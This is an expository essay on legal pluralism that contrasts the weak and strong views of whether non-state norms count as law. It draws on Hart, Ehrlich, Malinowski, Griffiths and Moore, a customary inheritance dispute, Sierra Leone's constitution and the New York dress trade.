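# Strong and Weak Legal Pluralism and the Question of What Counts as Law

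## The question and the concepts it needs

Legal pluralism is the presence of more than one legal order in the same social setting. A legal order is a body of norms that regulates the conduct of a group, together with any institutions that apply those norms. Anthropologists first studied legal pluralism in colonies, where European rulers had imposed their own law on top of the law people already lived by. Scholars have since extended the concept to industrial societies, the European Union, and the rules of international trade and sport. They still disagree about what makes a body of norms law, and above all whether a state has to accept it first.

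When a man dies, his brothers may claim his fields under a custom by which land passes through males, while his widow claims a share under the state's inheritance statute. In *A Reconstruction of Transnational Legal Pluralism and Law's Foundations*, the legal theorist Brian Tamanaha (2021) describes disputes of this kind in the Global South, where many rural communities run their affairs by custom. He notes that the brothers can cite the United Nations declaration on the rights of indigenous peoples, and the widow can cite the convention on discrimination against women.

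The answer matters a great deal to the widow. According to *Inheritance Law in Tanzania* (2020), a Georgetown study, customary law there generally gives a widow no inheritance, on the reasoning that her children will look after her. Even when a statute supports her claim, the dispute may continue. One widow told researchers writing in the *Mail & Guardian*, a South African newspaper, that her late husband's brother demanded a share when he heard she would receive money from the estate, and that she and his family were constantly fighting.

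Which of the two rules is law, and for whom? A judge in the capital would probably name the statute, while the village elders and most of the people who will go on living next to the land may well name the custom.

A norm is a standard that tells people what they must, may or must not do. State law consists of the norms that a state's own institutions make, identify and enforce. A custom is a norm that members of a group follow, and expect one another to follow, as the group's established way of doing things. Customs are usually unwritten, and chiefs or elders often apply them. Religious law consists of the norms that believers draw from sacred texts and from the jurists who interpret them. Muslim scholars, for example, interpret such texts when they issue a fatwa, an authoritative ruling. Writers often group custom, religious law and the rules of associations together as "non-state law".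 The label is convenient, but using it partly assumes that these norms are law, which is the matter in dispute.

Custom is the hardest of these words to define. The anthropologist Sally Falk Moore (2015) begins with a meeting of a dead man's relatives in rural Kilimanjaro in 1993. The Chagga people there regard the meeting as a matter of custom, but she shows that the idea of "customary law" has had a different significance under British rule, since independence and in anthropologists' theories. The brothers' rule may be older than the state or may owe its present form partly to colonial officials.

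Elders and judges also handle disputes differently. In the lecture *Ubiquity of Legal Pluralism and Its Consequences* (2023), Tamanaha explains that a state judge applies a written rule to the facts and decides who wins, while elders hear from the people involved and others in the community and look for an outcome that will restore peace. They might let the widow farm a plot for life without owning it. Tamanaha quotes a World Bank paper's figure that customary systems cover up to 90 percent of the population in parts of Africa, so for many widows the elders are the nearest forum, and a court is far away and expensive.

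### Hart's rules, from inside and outside

Many writers in this debate use the vocabulary of the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, even when they reject his conclusions. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart divides rules into two types. Primary rules require people to do or refrain from certain things, whether they wish to or not, such as paying taxes or not stealing. Secondary rules are rules about rules, which enable people to introduce new primary rules, change or abolish old ones, and decide disputes about them. For example, one secondary rule may let a parliament pass an inheritance act, and another may let a court decide what the act means.

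The important secondary rule for legal pluralism is the rule of recognition, which a system's officials use to tell its valid law from everything else. Pomona College's course notes, *Primary and secondary rules*, give the American example of a rule that counts as law because Congress has passed it and the President has signed it, as the Constitution provides. Hart writes in the chapter *The Foundations of a Legal System* that where people accept a rule of recognition, both officials and private persons have authoritative criteria for identifying their obligations. No further legal rule validates the rule of recognition, and the Pomona notes stress that it works only as long as people accept it.

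Hart's rule of recognition is easy to confuse with state recognition, which is a state's acceptance of somebody else's norm as law for the state's own purposes. A statute that requires judges to apply village custom to village land is an act of state recognition, while the rule of recognition makes the statute itself valid.

In the widow's country, the inheritance statute counts as law under the state's rule of recognition, and the custom may too. It is harder to say whether the village has its own rule of recognition. People there may agree on which elders speak for the custom but have no settled procedure for changing it. Hart thought customary orders lacked fully developed secondary rules and classed them as pre-legal.

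He also distinguished an internal from an external view of rules. People take the internal view when they use a rule to guide their own conduct and to judge other people's. Where custom gives a dead man's land to his brothers, a brother who says "this land is ours" takes the internal view. An anthropologist who reports that families in the district hand the land to the brothers, and reproach widows who resist, takes the external view.

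In *What is sociology of law?*, John Griffiths (2017) shows that being an insider to a legal system does not simply depend on being native to it. A foreigner who wants to know what French law provides on organ transplants has to reason as a French lawyer would, from the sources French lawyers treat as authoritative, and so becomes a virtual insider. A sociologist can observe that Roman law permitted slavery, and that this affected Roman life, without sharing a Roman's attitude to it.

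Hart called an external view "extreme" if the observer ignores that the people under observation use rules themselves. Griffiths grants that one might study human beings that way, as ethologists study animals, but thinks the observer would then lose sight of property, agreements and officials. He cites a reviewer's remark that "not everyone with a policeman's hat on his head is a policeman". Similarly, an observer cannot tell just by watching a man plough a field whether he inherited it or seized it.

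### Two early accounts of law without a state

Eugen Ehrlich (1862–1922) taught Roman law in Czernowitz, the capital of Bukowina, a province on the edge of the Austrian empire where Armenians, Germans, Jews, Romanians, Ruthenians and others lived side by side. He argued in a 1913 book that the centre of gravity of legal development lies in society itself, rather than in legislation, legal scholarship or judges' decisions. His "living law" is the law that "dominates life itself" even where no legal text has laid it down. David Nelken observes in *Eugen Ehrlich, Living Law, and Plural Legalities* (2008) that this definition is largely an instruction to look for law in contracts and other legal documents, and by directly observing commerce, customs and associations, including associations the state disapproves of.

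Ehrlich thought that every association, whether a family, a farm or a firm, has an inner order that lets its members get along, and that law is the more or less formal expression of this order. *A Note on Eugen Ehrlich and the Production of Legal Knowledge* (Ziegert 1998) quotes his example of a lease. The written contract surrounds the tenant with such a "barbed-wire fence of paragraphs" that it seems a marvel he can move at all. Yet he gets on very well, because people in practical affairs are anxious to deal peaceably with each other. Ehrlich also pointed to young people who hand their wages to their parents, and to businessmen who do not insist on payment from their debtors. Someone who had read only the legal code would misjudge what these people expect of one another.

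Nelken thinks Ehrlich's text gives little support to later readers who often took him for a champion of ethnic communities and their separate laws, since Ehrlich meant his claims to hold anywhere, for banks as much as for peasant holdings. People in Bukovina also used Austrian state law, contrary to the textbook account that it had little effect there. Fuchs (2021), in *Litigious Bukovina*, analysed the monarchy's legal statistics and found an extraordinarily high rate of litigation, which he attributes to economic hardship and, most likely, to the unintended effects of reforms in civil procedure. People who had a living law of their own were also suing each other in the emperor's courts. Similarly, the widow may live by village custom in most things and still go to a judge about the land.

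Bronislaw Malinowski based his account of law on fieldwork in the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea. Anthropologists of his day generally assumed that "savages" had no law except custom and obeyed all of it automatically. Malinowski (1926) rejected both assumptions in *Crime and Custom in Savage Society*. Islanders kept the rules of a game because breaking them spoils the game, and the rules of magical rites because they feared supernatural penalties. Rules of law were "one well-defined category within the body of custom", and people felt them to be the obligations of one person and the rightful claims of another.

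Malinowski argued that mutual dependence held people to such obligations. Each islander relied on the services of others over long periods, so anyone who shirked would suffer for it later. Publicity added to the pressure, because people met most of their obligations in public ceremonies, where vanity and ambition pushed them to be generous. The system also rewarded people for giving more than they owed. Malinowski found little that resembled a court. In a public quarrel known as *yakala*, the parties and their relatives harangued one another, but no third party pronounced a sentence, and the two sides seldom reached agreement on the spot. He thought the practice mattered little to the real force of law.

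This is law with hardly any of Hart's secondary rules. Malinowski conceded that his evidence came from one province of Melanesia, though he predicted that others would find the same machinery elsewhere. His definition is hard to apply to the land dispute because it requires a claim on one side and an acknowledged duty on the other, and a widow who goes to court is refusing to acknowledge any duty. The definition could require only that most widows in the village accept the custom, but then whether the custom is law would depend on whose acceptance the observer chooses to count. Friends and business partners also have reciprocal obligations, and it is hard to narrow the definition to exclude them.

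### From the colony to the factory

*Legal Pluralism* (1988), by the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, is the standard history of how the field grew. Early in the twentieth century, anthropologists wanted to know how villagers in Africa, Asia and the Pacific kept order without European law. They gradually realised that colonised peoples had both indigenous and European law. In Africa, the British and the French incorporated customary law into their own systems so long as it was not "repugnant to natural justice, equity, and good conscience". Merry calls research on these encounters between indigenous and European law "classic legal pluralism".

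In the late 1970s, scholars began to look for plural orders in the United States, Britain and other industrial countries. This "new legal pluralism" covered factories, corporations and universities, some of which have written codes, tribunals and security forces. It also covered families and work groups, whose members may hardly notice that they are following rules. Many of these scholars, including Marc Galanter, Moore and Boaventura de Sousa Santos, had started their research in postcolonial societies. Merry thinks this was probably no coincidence, because legal pluralism was obvious there.

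Ideas about how the orders affect each other changed as well. Early researchers tended to describe them as parallel and separate. In the 1960s and early 1970s, several studies described state law as able to remake a society, and disappointments followed. Merry cites research by June Starr and Jonathan Pool on Turkey, which in 1926 replaced Islamic Ottoman law with the Swiss civil code. Most Turks kept following customs incompatible with the new code, although women slowly began to take more family problems to court. By the 1980s, researchers were more interested in how state law and other orders shape one another.

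Merry wrote that the colonial and industrial settings make "odd companions" at first sight. A colonial power openly imposed its law on people whose own law looked quite different, so an observer could readily tell the orders apart. In an industrial country, workplace rules blend into ordinary life, and a scholar has to argue that they amount to a legal order at all. The definition of law therefore mattered far more in studies of industrial countries than it had in the earlier colonial studies. On closer inspection, Merry found the two settings less far apart. Colonial law never penetrated fully and met pockets of resistance, while state law in industrial countries remains the ultimate source of coercive power over other orders. She concluded that studying the two settings together helps scholars understand how plural orders interact.

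### What exists, what to call it and what to obey

Writers on legal pluralism often conflate the questions of what exists, what the word "law" should cover, and what people ought to obey.

Researchers can, at least in principle, use fieldwork and court records to find out which rules exist in practice. They can find out who is farming the land a year after the funeral, whether the neighbours side with the brothers, and whether the police will carry out a court order if the widow obtains one. They may find that the custom governs most families and the statute governs the few who can afford a lawyer.

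People who agree on all of this may still disagree about whether to call the brothers' rule law. Griffiths holds that the right definition depends on what one wants to find out. Someone who wants to know the traffic rules of English law can define law as the commands of the sovereign, or some modern equivalent. Someone who wants to know how order is kept on English roads will do better to treat law as a kind of social control, meaning the ways a group gets its members to follow its rules. This is sensible advice for researchers, but the choice of word can still do harm. Colonial authorities that denied a people had any law could then deny that it had property rights.

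Whether someone should obey a rule is also a separate question from whether the rule is law. The widow can, without contradiction, accept that the custom is law in her village, think it unjust, and conclude that she owes it no obedience. Her sister-in-law might, just as consistently, think that only the statute is law and still advise her to give way to keep peace in the family.

The judge who hears the case has a narrower task than any of these. He has to decide which rule is valid in the system he serves, using that system's rule of recognition. His ruling may settle who gets the land, but it does not show that the villagers have no legal order of their own or that they ought to give it up.

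The two main positions in the debate, which Griffiths named, differ over the state's role. In weak legal pluralism, a state permits different bodies of rules for different groups or matters within its own legal order. In strong legal pluralism, legal orders that do not belong to a single system coexist in one social group, whether or not any state accepts them. The brothers' custom is law on the weak view only if the state permits it, but on the strong view it may already have been law, whatever the judge decides.

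## The state-centred view and weak pluralism

Many lawyers would say that only the judge in the capital can state the law on the widow's case, and that the villagers have a custom, not law. Griffiths called this view legal centralism. Gordon Woodman's 1998 survey of the concept of legal pluralism quotes his definition, which says that law "is and should be the law of the state", is the same for everyone, excludes all other law and belongs to a single set of state institutions. Griffiths added that centralists think churches, families, associations and businesses are and should be subordinate to the state.

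Griffiths opposed the state-centred view, and said that one purpose of his article was "simple debunking". His definition of the view combines a claim about what law is with a claim about how a state should arrange it, and people can hold either without the other. For example, a reformer may accept that village custom is law but want parliament to abolish it, while someone else may deny that custom is law and still want the state to leave the village alone.

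### The case for the state

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people who judge their own disputes will go on disagreeing, so they need a sovereign whose decision is final. He thought a long-standing custom had the force of law because the sovereign consented to it by staying silent, not because of its age. *Legal Positivism* (Green, 2009) identifies Hobbes and David Hume as the source of the modern doctrine that law is whatever people have posited, including what they have ordered, practised or tolerated. That doctrine allows custom to count as law, but Hobbes also required that the sovereign tolerate it.

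The land dispute shows why a final arbiter is needed. If the elders rule for the brothers and the judge rules for the widow, and neither outranks the other, the stronger side will probably keep the fields. The philosopher Joseph Raz made rank part of his account of a legal system. As Jorge Fabra-Zamora explains in *Legal Pluralism and Analytical Jurisprudence* (*McGill Law Journal*), Raz held that the officials of a legal system claim authority to regulate any kind of behaviour and to permit or outlaw every other institution in society. They must make this claim in what they say and do, but they need not succeed.

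Raz also thought that states had a special position. In the abstract of a 2014 draft, he called state law the most comprehensive law-based organisation within its domain, at least until now. He pointed to its independence of outside bodies and to the legitimacy that many of its subjects acknowledge. In the more guarded abstract of the published chapter, *Why the State?* (2017), he allows that even if state law is pre-eminent, scholars may understand it better by studying it alongside other kinds of law.

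People can also look up state law. Hart described a community with only customary rules, where nobody can settle doubts about what the rules are, change them deliberately, or decide with authority whether someone has broken them. He thought that adding secondary rules to cure these defects was as important as inventing the wheel. One such rule, in the revised text of Sierra Leone's 1991 constitution published by the Constitute Project, makes a statutory instrument, such as a regulation made under an act of parliament, void unless the government publishes it in the official gazette within 28 days. A widow who wants to know which custom the elders will apply has no gazette to consult, and may hear one version from her husband's family and another from her own.

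The same constitution forbids anyone to raise an armed force unless an act of parliament authorises it. Someone has to put the widow on the land or keep her off it. If the police do it under a court order, she can appeal, and voters can replace the government that commands the police. She has neither remedy if her brothers-in-law and their friends do it. How far this argument applies to her depends on whether she can reach a court and whether the police will act on its orders.

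In 2003, the European Court of Human Rights relied on equal treatment when it upheld Turkey's dissolution of the Refah (Welfare) Party, which had won about 22 percent of the vote in the 1995 general election. The Court took two speeches that the party's chairman, Necmettin Erbakan, gave in 1993 as evidence that Refah wanted a plurality of legal systems, in which people would live under the private law of their own religion. It held that this would sort everyone by religion and give them rights on that basis, and that the state would no longer guarantee the same rights to all. It added that a state may refuse to apply religious rules that favour men in divorce or inheritance. In a separate opinion, Judge Kovler regretted that the Court had not looked more closely at plural legal systems, which he considered well established in ancient and modern practice.

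The Court's reasons are strongest against a scheme that assigns people to religious rules regardless of their wishes. They also concern what a state should allow. The judges did not need to deny that religious rules are law, and they referred to them as rules of law.

Simon Roberts, who taught law and anthropology in London, defended the narrow use of the word "law" without claiming that state law was better than anything else. In *Against Legal Pluralism* (1998), he argued that the Western idea of law grew out of a particular history, first of secular government in Europe and later of colonial rule. Scholars who call a village's way of keeping order "law" bring that history along with the word, and end up defining the villagers' practices for them. Roberts recalled that Paul Bohannan, an anthropologist who studied the Tiv of Nigeria, had warned against using the folk categories of one's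 own society to analyse everyone else's. Roberts welcomed much of what pluralists had found, including that order does not come only from the people in power, but he objected to their bringing neglected practices to light by relabelling them as law.

This is a good reason not to assume that elders are doing what judges do. The reason is weaker where people already argue in legal terms, as the brothers do when they cite a United Nations declaration. Roberts himself noted that anyone who sits in the local courts of a former colony will hear phrases that plainly come from the Bible or from lawyers.

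### How a state takes in other people's rules

States that practise weak pluralism do not meet Griffiths's definition of centralism, because they do not apply the same rules to everyone, but they still decide which rules are valid. The French sociologist Georges Gurvitch recognised in 1935 that a person could accept this variety and remain a centralist. Woodman explains that Gurvitch separated the formal sources of law, such as statutes and court practice, from the social facts that give those sources their authority, so someone could accept any number of formal sources and still trace all their authority to the state. Gurvitch thought that trade unions, churches, factories and cooperatives also generated law.

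A state that wants its courts to apply custom or religious law first needs a rule for deciding which cases that law governs. The rule may depend on a person's religion or community, so that a Muslim's estate passes under Islamic law and a Christian's under a statute. It may also depend on the type of transaction, as when merchants have their own judges and standards of proof.

The court then has to find out what the selected rules are. Judges from Britain seldom knew the customs of the districts they served. In Sierra Leone's provinces, according to GlobaLex's *Sierra Leone Legal System and Legal Research*, the magistrates were often district officers, administrators who had studied some law. In *Angu v Attah*, a 1916 case from the Gold Coast, the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for British colonies, held that parties had to prove a custom through witnesses who knew it. Once parties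 had proved the same custom often enough, courts could apply it without further evidence. This process could turn a custom from a disputed fact into a rule for later cases, and it may alter the custom itself.

Finally, a limiting clause sets out which customs judges must refuse. The British clause barred customs repugnant to "natural justice, equity and good conscience", but did not specify whose sense of justice applied. In *Gwao bin Kilimo v Kisunda bin Ifuti* (1938), a judge in Tanganyika, now mainland Tanzania, refused to enforce a local custom that allowed a father's property to be used towards satisfying a judgment against his son. The judge held that a British court could apply only a British standard of justice.

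In *Eshugbayi Eleko*, a Nigerian case of 1931, the Privy Council held that a court could reject a barbarous custom but could not turn it into a milder one, because a custom owes its validity to the assent of the community that lives by it. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with legal centralism, because it suggests that the custom was valid before any colonial judge heard of it. A centralist can reply that assent makes it valid only as a custom, and that it becomes law when a statute requires judges to apply it. The court would issue the same order on either reading, so its records cannot be used to decide between them.

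Raz thought that legal systems are "open", meaning they can give force to norms that do not belong to them. An English court may apply French law to a contract without making French law part of English law. A state could likewise have its courts enforce village custom as somebody else's law, or it could declare the custom part of its own law.

### Sierra Leone

Sierra Leone chose to make custom part of its own law. Section 170 of the constitution, in the Constitute Project's text, lists the common law among the laws of the country and says that it includes "the rules of customary law", defined as "the rules of law which by custom are applicable to particular communities". The definition is partly circular, because it assumes that some customary rules are rules of law without explaining how to identify them. The higher courts provide part of the answer, since section 170 expressly includes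 the customary rules that they have determined.

Under older statutes, a dead person's status helped determine which rules governed the estate. Under the Local Courts Act of 1963, as GlobaLex describes it, local courts could administer the estates of people who were "natives" and subject to customary law. The *Administrator of Estates Act* (1946) applied throughout the country except to the estate, or the part of an estate, of a "deceased native" that fell within a local court's jurisdiction. The widows of two men with similar fields and families could therefore come under different systems, one under the act and the other under the local court. The reference to part of an estate suggests that even one man's property could be divided between the two.

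The constitution also has a limiting clause, which makes it the supreme law and voids any conflicting law, including customary law, "to the extent of the inconsistency". A judge applying this clause can compare a custom with a written text, whereas a colonial judge consulted his conscience. The judge may also be able to strike out the offending part of a custom and leave the rest, which the Privy Council's reasoning in *Eleko* seemed to rule out. For widows, however, the clause has had a large gap, because section 27 of the constitution, which prohibits discriminatory laws, exempts laws on marriage, divorce and the inheritance of property.

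A 2005 World Bank paper put about 85 percent of Sierra Leone's people under customary jurisdiction, as Tamanaha reports in *A Reconstruction of Transnational Legal Pluralism and Law’s Foundations*. The figure is more than twenty years old and does not show how many of these people take their disputes to a chief or a local court. The same paper observed that in many such countries, systems of justice seem to work almost completely independently of the official one.

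So the brothers' custom could formally be state law even if the people who follow it never think about the constitution. If parliament repealed section 170, they would probably go on claiming the fields. Griffiths called state-recognised custom "weak" pluralism because he thought the state's permission left legal centralism intact. But a custom can have the state's permission and also be one that people would follow without it.

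Shahar, in *State, Society and the Relations Between Them*, objects that Griffiths's distinction treats the state as unified and clearly separate from society. Sierra Leone's local courts are hard to classify as part of either one, because a statute creates them but they apply customs that no legislature wrote.

### Three early definitions

Three legal scholars tried to define legal pluralism in the 1970s, and all counted variety within state law as one form of it. Each also accepted that law could exist outside the state, so none was a centralist. Woodman sets out their definitions side by side.

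John Gilissen, who edited the 1971 collection *Le pluralisme juridique*, contrasted pluralism with monism, which he took to be the view that the state is the only source of law. His examples of pluralism within the state include separate rules and judges for commercial cases. Woodman calls this "state law pluralism" and infers that Gilissen thought it the less important kind.

Jacques Vanderlinden, writing in the same volume, defined legal pluralism as the existence, within a particular society, of different legal mechanisms that apply to identical situations. A "mechanism" could be as small as a single rule. Where different rules govern different situations, he called this a plurality of law rather than legal pluralism. Woodman reads "identical" to mean that the relevant facts are the same except for the one that determines which rules apply. The two widows in Sierra Leone meet this test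 because their cases differ only in their husbands' status.

Vanderlinden also distinguished controlled from independent pluralism. Controlled pluralism seems to correspond to pluralism within state law. Its parts can almost always be reconciled, if only because a higher norm determines which one prevails. In independent pluralism, state law is one element among others, and the elements may contradict each other without a common norm to settle the conflict. The widow may then hold a court order while the brothers hold a ruling from the elders, and each side may regard the other's as worthless.

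Barry Hooker's *Legal Pluralism* (1975) is a comparative study of the systems that resulted when colonial powers carried whole bodies of law across cultural boundaries. Hooker dropped the reference to a society and defined legal pluralism as "the situation in which two or more laws interact". He therefore did not have to decide where one society ends and another begins, but he did not explain what counts as interaction. He studied mainly the doctrines of state law, and claimed that state law frequently prevails in practice when it conflicts with other law. Often it does not, as when some Turks kept their marriage customs for decades after the 1926 civil code. Griffiths later attacked all three definitions while developing his own.

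### Did legal philosophers equate law with the state?

Woodman believed that the great majority of legal theorists still accepted legal centralism in 1998. In the *McGill Law Journal*, Fabra-Zamora replies that the leading analytical philosophers of law, who try to explain what law is and how it differs from morality and social norms, never held the view. He concedes that the centralist label may fit Jeremy Bentham and John Austin, who explained law as a sovereign's commands, as well as some twentieth-century lawyers and officials. He defends Hans Kelsen, Hart and Raz against it.

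Kelsen's view of law is less state-centred than his phrase "identity of law and state" suggests. He used "state" to mean any organised political community, and he counted the norms of the ancient Babylonians and the Ashanti of West Africa as law. In his view, they shared with modern law the technique of threatening coercion to get people to behave as desired. Kelsen also called himself a monist, but this was a thesis about how international and domestic law fit together as norms, and it is compatible with several legal orders operating in one place.

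Hart took the legal systems of modern states as the clear standard cases of law. Fabra-Zamora quotes Roger Cotterrell's observation that nothing in Hart's book requires the officials who follow secondary rules to be state officials. Priests, village elders or a club's committee might qualify. On this reading Hart is not a centralist, but his theory may count too many things as law, since sports leagues and universities also have officials and secondary rules. Hart also distinguished law from a legal system, and Fabra-Zamora argues that Hart could therefore treat "primitive" law and international law as law even though he thought they lacked a system's structure.

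Raz was the most openly state-centred of the three, yet he wrote that religions and tribes can have legal systems. An indigenous community whose members claim that their ancient norms rank above national law would meet his requirement of supremacy, but a village whose elders accept that the High Court can overrule them might not.

The reply successfully answers the charge that these philosophers equated law with the state, but it does less to explain the village's customary law. In a later article, *The Conceptual Problems Arising from Legal Pluralism*, Fabra-Zamora (2022) agrees with pluralists that the standard theories neglected norms that govern millions of people. Because those theories start from the state, they tend to describe custom by what it lacks, such as officials or a hierarchy of norms, and so treat it as borderline or incomplete law. He suspects that they may be unable to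 explain what is distinctive about custom.

Fabra-Zamora also points out that pluralists often expect too much to follow from calling something "law". A judge can settle a case by a social norm he does not regard as law, and can recognise that another country has law without applying it. So the judge in the widow's case could deny that the custom is law and still take it into account, or accept that it is law and still rule against the brothers.

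### How old is the state's monopoly?

Historians object that legal centralists have mistaken a recent arrangement for the nature of law. Humfress (2023), in *Legal Pluralism's Other*, describes the centralised state with a near monopoly of force as a modern exception. Fabra-Zamora gives earlier examples of plural law. Rome had one body of law for its citizens and another, the *ius gentium*, that also covered foreigners. Local, personal and religious laws mingled in medieval Europe, and the Ottoman Empire also had plural legal orders.

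Humfress examines a casebook from Iran, *A Thousand Judgements*, which the judge and theologian Farroxmard i Wahrāmān probably compiled in the 620s or 630s. He drew real and hypothetical cases from court records, wills and the commentaries of jurists. The preface invokes the god Ohrmizd and calls the book a weapon for defeating evil. The book's modern editor considers the cases strictly legal and finds the preface strangely different from them. Humfress warns historians against dividing ancient material into "legal" and "religious" parts, because that division is modern.

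The casebook came from a kingdom's courts, so it is better evidence against the view that law is separate from religion than against the view that law is tied to government. Medieval Europe is harder for centralists to explain because no single authority there stood above all the courts.

Roberts could accept most of this history. In *After government?* (2005), he observed that Western scholars treated law as state law for most of the twentieth century, and that pluralists had since tried to loosen the connection between the two. According to Humfress, Roberts thought that law accompanies centralisation, which at a certain point produced the nation state. On that view, law can be much older than the modern state, but people without a central government have order but no law. Malinowski had rejected that conclusion in his work on the Trobriand Islands.

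Humfress also criticises the pluralists, arguing that they too take the state as their standard when they describe religious or indigenous law as "non-state" law, or as an additional form beside the official one. In her view, the priests and jurists of the ancient world were legal innovators in their own right, and had no official law of the modern kind to add to.

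## Strong pluralism: law without the state's permission

Griffiths made the case for strong legal pluralism in "What is Legal Pluralism?", an article he first presented in 1979 and published in the *Journal of Legal Pluralism and Unofficial Law* in 1986. He wanted a "descriptive" conception of legal pluralism that would let researchers compare the amount and type of pluralism in different societies. Woodman notes that Merry, in a 1988 survey, already treated Griffiths's definition as generally accepted.

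Griffiths defined legal pluralism as "the presence in a social field of more than one legal order". A social field is, roughly, any setting in which people regularly deal with one another, such as a village or a trade. Woodman prefers a longer version in the body of Griffiths's article because it refers to behaviour, requiring people in the field to act in accordance with more than one legal order. Under that version, an inheritance statute that nobody in a village acts on would not make the village legally plural, while a custom that people follow would count even if a statute had abolished it. Griffiths wrote of legal orders rather than legal systems because he thought "system" suggested something complete, orderly and static.

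### The state's claim and the facts

Griffiths's main charge against legal centralism was that scholars had mistaken an ideology for a description. States claim that their law excludes all other law, and their officials may act on that claim, but it does not follow that everyone in the territory lives by state law alone. Finding out whether they do requires observing how people there live.

Griffiths used Hooker's book as an example because the sources it listed set out the formal rules of state law. He concluded that Hooker had analysed legal doctrine rather than described "an empirical phenomenon". A scholar who studied Sierra Leone this way would learn that the constitution voids conflicting customs, but not whether anyone had given one up. Merry reports that Griffiths called the lawyers' conception of pluralism "juristic" and his own a "social science" conception.

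His distinction between weak and strong pluralism follows from this charge. Suppose a state applies commercial law to sales between merchants and general contract law to all other sales. Griffiths found this unremarkable, because every legal system, however uniform, has different rules for what it treats as different situations. A state that applies Islamic law to Muslims' estates and a statute to Christians' estates does the same thing on a larger scale. It has one legal order and decides how much diversity to allow within it.

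Griffiths rejected Vanderlinden's test of "identical situations" because observation alone cannot establish whether two situations are the same. Whether a merchant's sale is the same as a neighbour's depends on which facts the law makes relevant. In the case of the two widows in Sierra Leone, a legislator who thinks that a husband's legal status matters will say that the widows are in different situations. A critic who thinks it should not matter will say that the law treats one situation in two ways.

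*A Reconstruction of Transnational Legal Pluralism and Law's Foundations* notes that Griffiths distinguished sharply between strong and weak pluralism, writing that the weak sense had little to do with the subject of his article. Woodman and Shahar both doubt that the distinction is so clear. As Woodman reads Griffiths, the state fully absorbs a custom only if it destroys the autonomy of the social field in which people follow it. A village custom can therefore still belong to a separate legal order even if judges also enforce it.

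### From levels to fields

Griffiths looked to the ways groups regulate themselves, rather than to the state's permission, to explain what makes a norm law. He began with other people's theories.

Leopold Pospisil, a Yale anthropologist who studied the Kapauku of New Guinea, held that every functioning group and subgroup in a society has its own legal system. He arranged these groups in levels, with each group containing several from the level below. A widow might then be subject to the rules of her household, her lineage, and her village, and these rules might contradict one another. A society need not have a legal system that covers all its members, and Pospisil found none that covered Kapauku society as a whole.

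Griffiths thought this picture was too neat. Clubs, guilds, churches, factories and gangs all have their own rules, but they do not nest inside one another. If the widow belongs to a church with members in twenty villages, the church is neither above nor below her lineage.

The social anthropologist M. G. Smith took the corporation as his unit of analysis in *Corporations and Society* (1974). By a corporation he meant a lasting group with a definite membership and its own procedures for running its common affairs, so a lineage could qualify as well as a company. In his view, each corporation had its own legal order. Griffiths liked the idea that a group's law is the whole of its self-regulation, but he objected that Smith, like Pospisil, began with a whole society and then looked for legal orders inside it. A family with branches in three countries, for example, may have firm rules about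 marriage and money, but it is hard to say which society contains it.

Ehrlich's associations, such as a farm or a family, were looser than Smith's corporations, but Griffiths read Ehrlich as tying law to groups that people belong to, too. Dealers in a market may have strict expectations of one another without belonging to any common body, and a theory of associations tends to miss such expectations.

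Griffiths finally adopted Sally Falk Moore's concept of the semi-autonomous social field. In *Law and Social Change*, Moore (1973) defined such a field as a setting that can make its own rules and can coerce or induce people to comply, but is also open to rules and pressures from the world around it. The definition does not depend on how the field is organised, so a company may be a field, and so may a market in which several companies deal with one another. Moore thought complete autonomy and complete domination were both rare. No group in a modern state is wholly beyond the reach of state law, and even prisons and armies usually have an underlife with some autonomy.

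Griffiths concluded that law is the self-regulation of a semi-autonomous social field. Legal pluralism arises wherever these fields overlap, so that the same people are subject to the rules of more than one. The state has no special place in this definition, so two overlapping non-state orders are enough for legal pluralism. Woodman complains, however, that researchers almost always study cases in which one of the orders is the state's.

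Woodman also doubts that Moore's fields have clear boundaries. The people who make a rule are often not the people who have to follow it, and different rules from the same source may bind different groups. This is awkward for Griffiths in particular, because comparing the amount of legal pluralism in two societies requires a way of telling one legal order from another.

Carol Greenhouse, an anthropologist who studies law in the United States, raised another objection. Griffiths had concluded that legal pluralism and "social pluralism" coincide, and Merry had recommended treating legal pluralism as more or less a synonym for cultural pluralism. In *Legal Pluralism and Cultural Difference*, Greenhouse replied that equating them makes law a marker of cultural identity, an idea that nation-states use to justify themselves. She is right that a legal order need not match a culture. The widow and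 her brothers-in-law may share a language, a church and a village and still disagree about the land. But her objection is stronger against Merry's version than against Griffiths's, because Moore's definition doesn't require the people in a field to share a culture. Greenhouse herself reads Moore as asking for research on the political connections between fields.

### Favours and contracts in the dress trade

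Moore illustrated the concept with two cases. The first was the trade in expensive ready-made dresses in New York. She read some books and talked to people in the trade, but did no fieldwork. She relied in particular on one informant who had been in close contact with the trade for many years and knew it from the workshop side.

Jobbers designed the dresses, bought the cloth and showed the finished garments to retailers, while contractors ran the workshops that cut and sewed them. The jobber's production man decided how much work each contractor received. He bargained over the price of each style with the contractor's "floor lady", who supervised the workroom and was its main union representative. The jobber's examiner then inspected the dresses and sent back any that were not good enough.

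A contract between the employers' association and the International Ladies' Garment Workers' Union fixed wages and hours. According to Moore, nobody could have made a profit without regularly breaking it. Each design sold at a particular moment, so in a busy season people worked many more hours than the contract allowed. When business was slack, the contractor paid workers who had nothing to do, and a floor lady might draw her wages while she cruised around the world. The union employed a full-time business agent to see that both sides obeyed the rules, but he and the contractor understood that he would not enforce the contract to the letter.

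In return, the contractor might give the agent whiskey at Christmas, presents when a child was born or graduated, and dresses for his wife that retailed at $300 each. If the agent went into hospital, the contractor visited him. The production man and the examiner also received gifts, since either could ruin a contractor by withholding work or rejecting it. Contractors exchanged credit in much the same way, borrowing from their workers' savings, lending money to production men, and letting jobbers pay many months late without interest.

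Nobody could sue over a missing Christmas present, but a contractor who neglected these relationships would be out of business. Moore observed that one could call the gifts bribes or moral obligations, depending on what one wanted to stress. The people involved presented the gifts as acts of friendship, and she called the relationships "fictive friendships". She also mentioned contractors using flattery and sexual attentions in dealing with women in both businesses. She wrote from the contractor's point of view, so her account doesn't show how much choice the women felt they had.

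State law was important in this trade even when nobody went to court. Without labour law, the business agent would have had no power to enforce the contract, and so nothing to trade for the whiskey. A contractor who was patient with a jobber's late payment was doing a favour only because he had a legal right to be paid promptly. Moore argues that people used their legal rights as bargaining chips.

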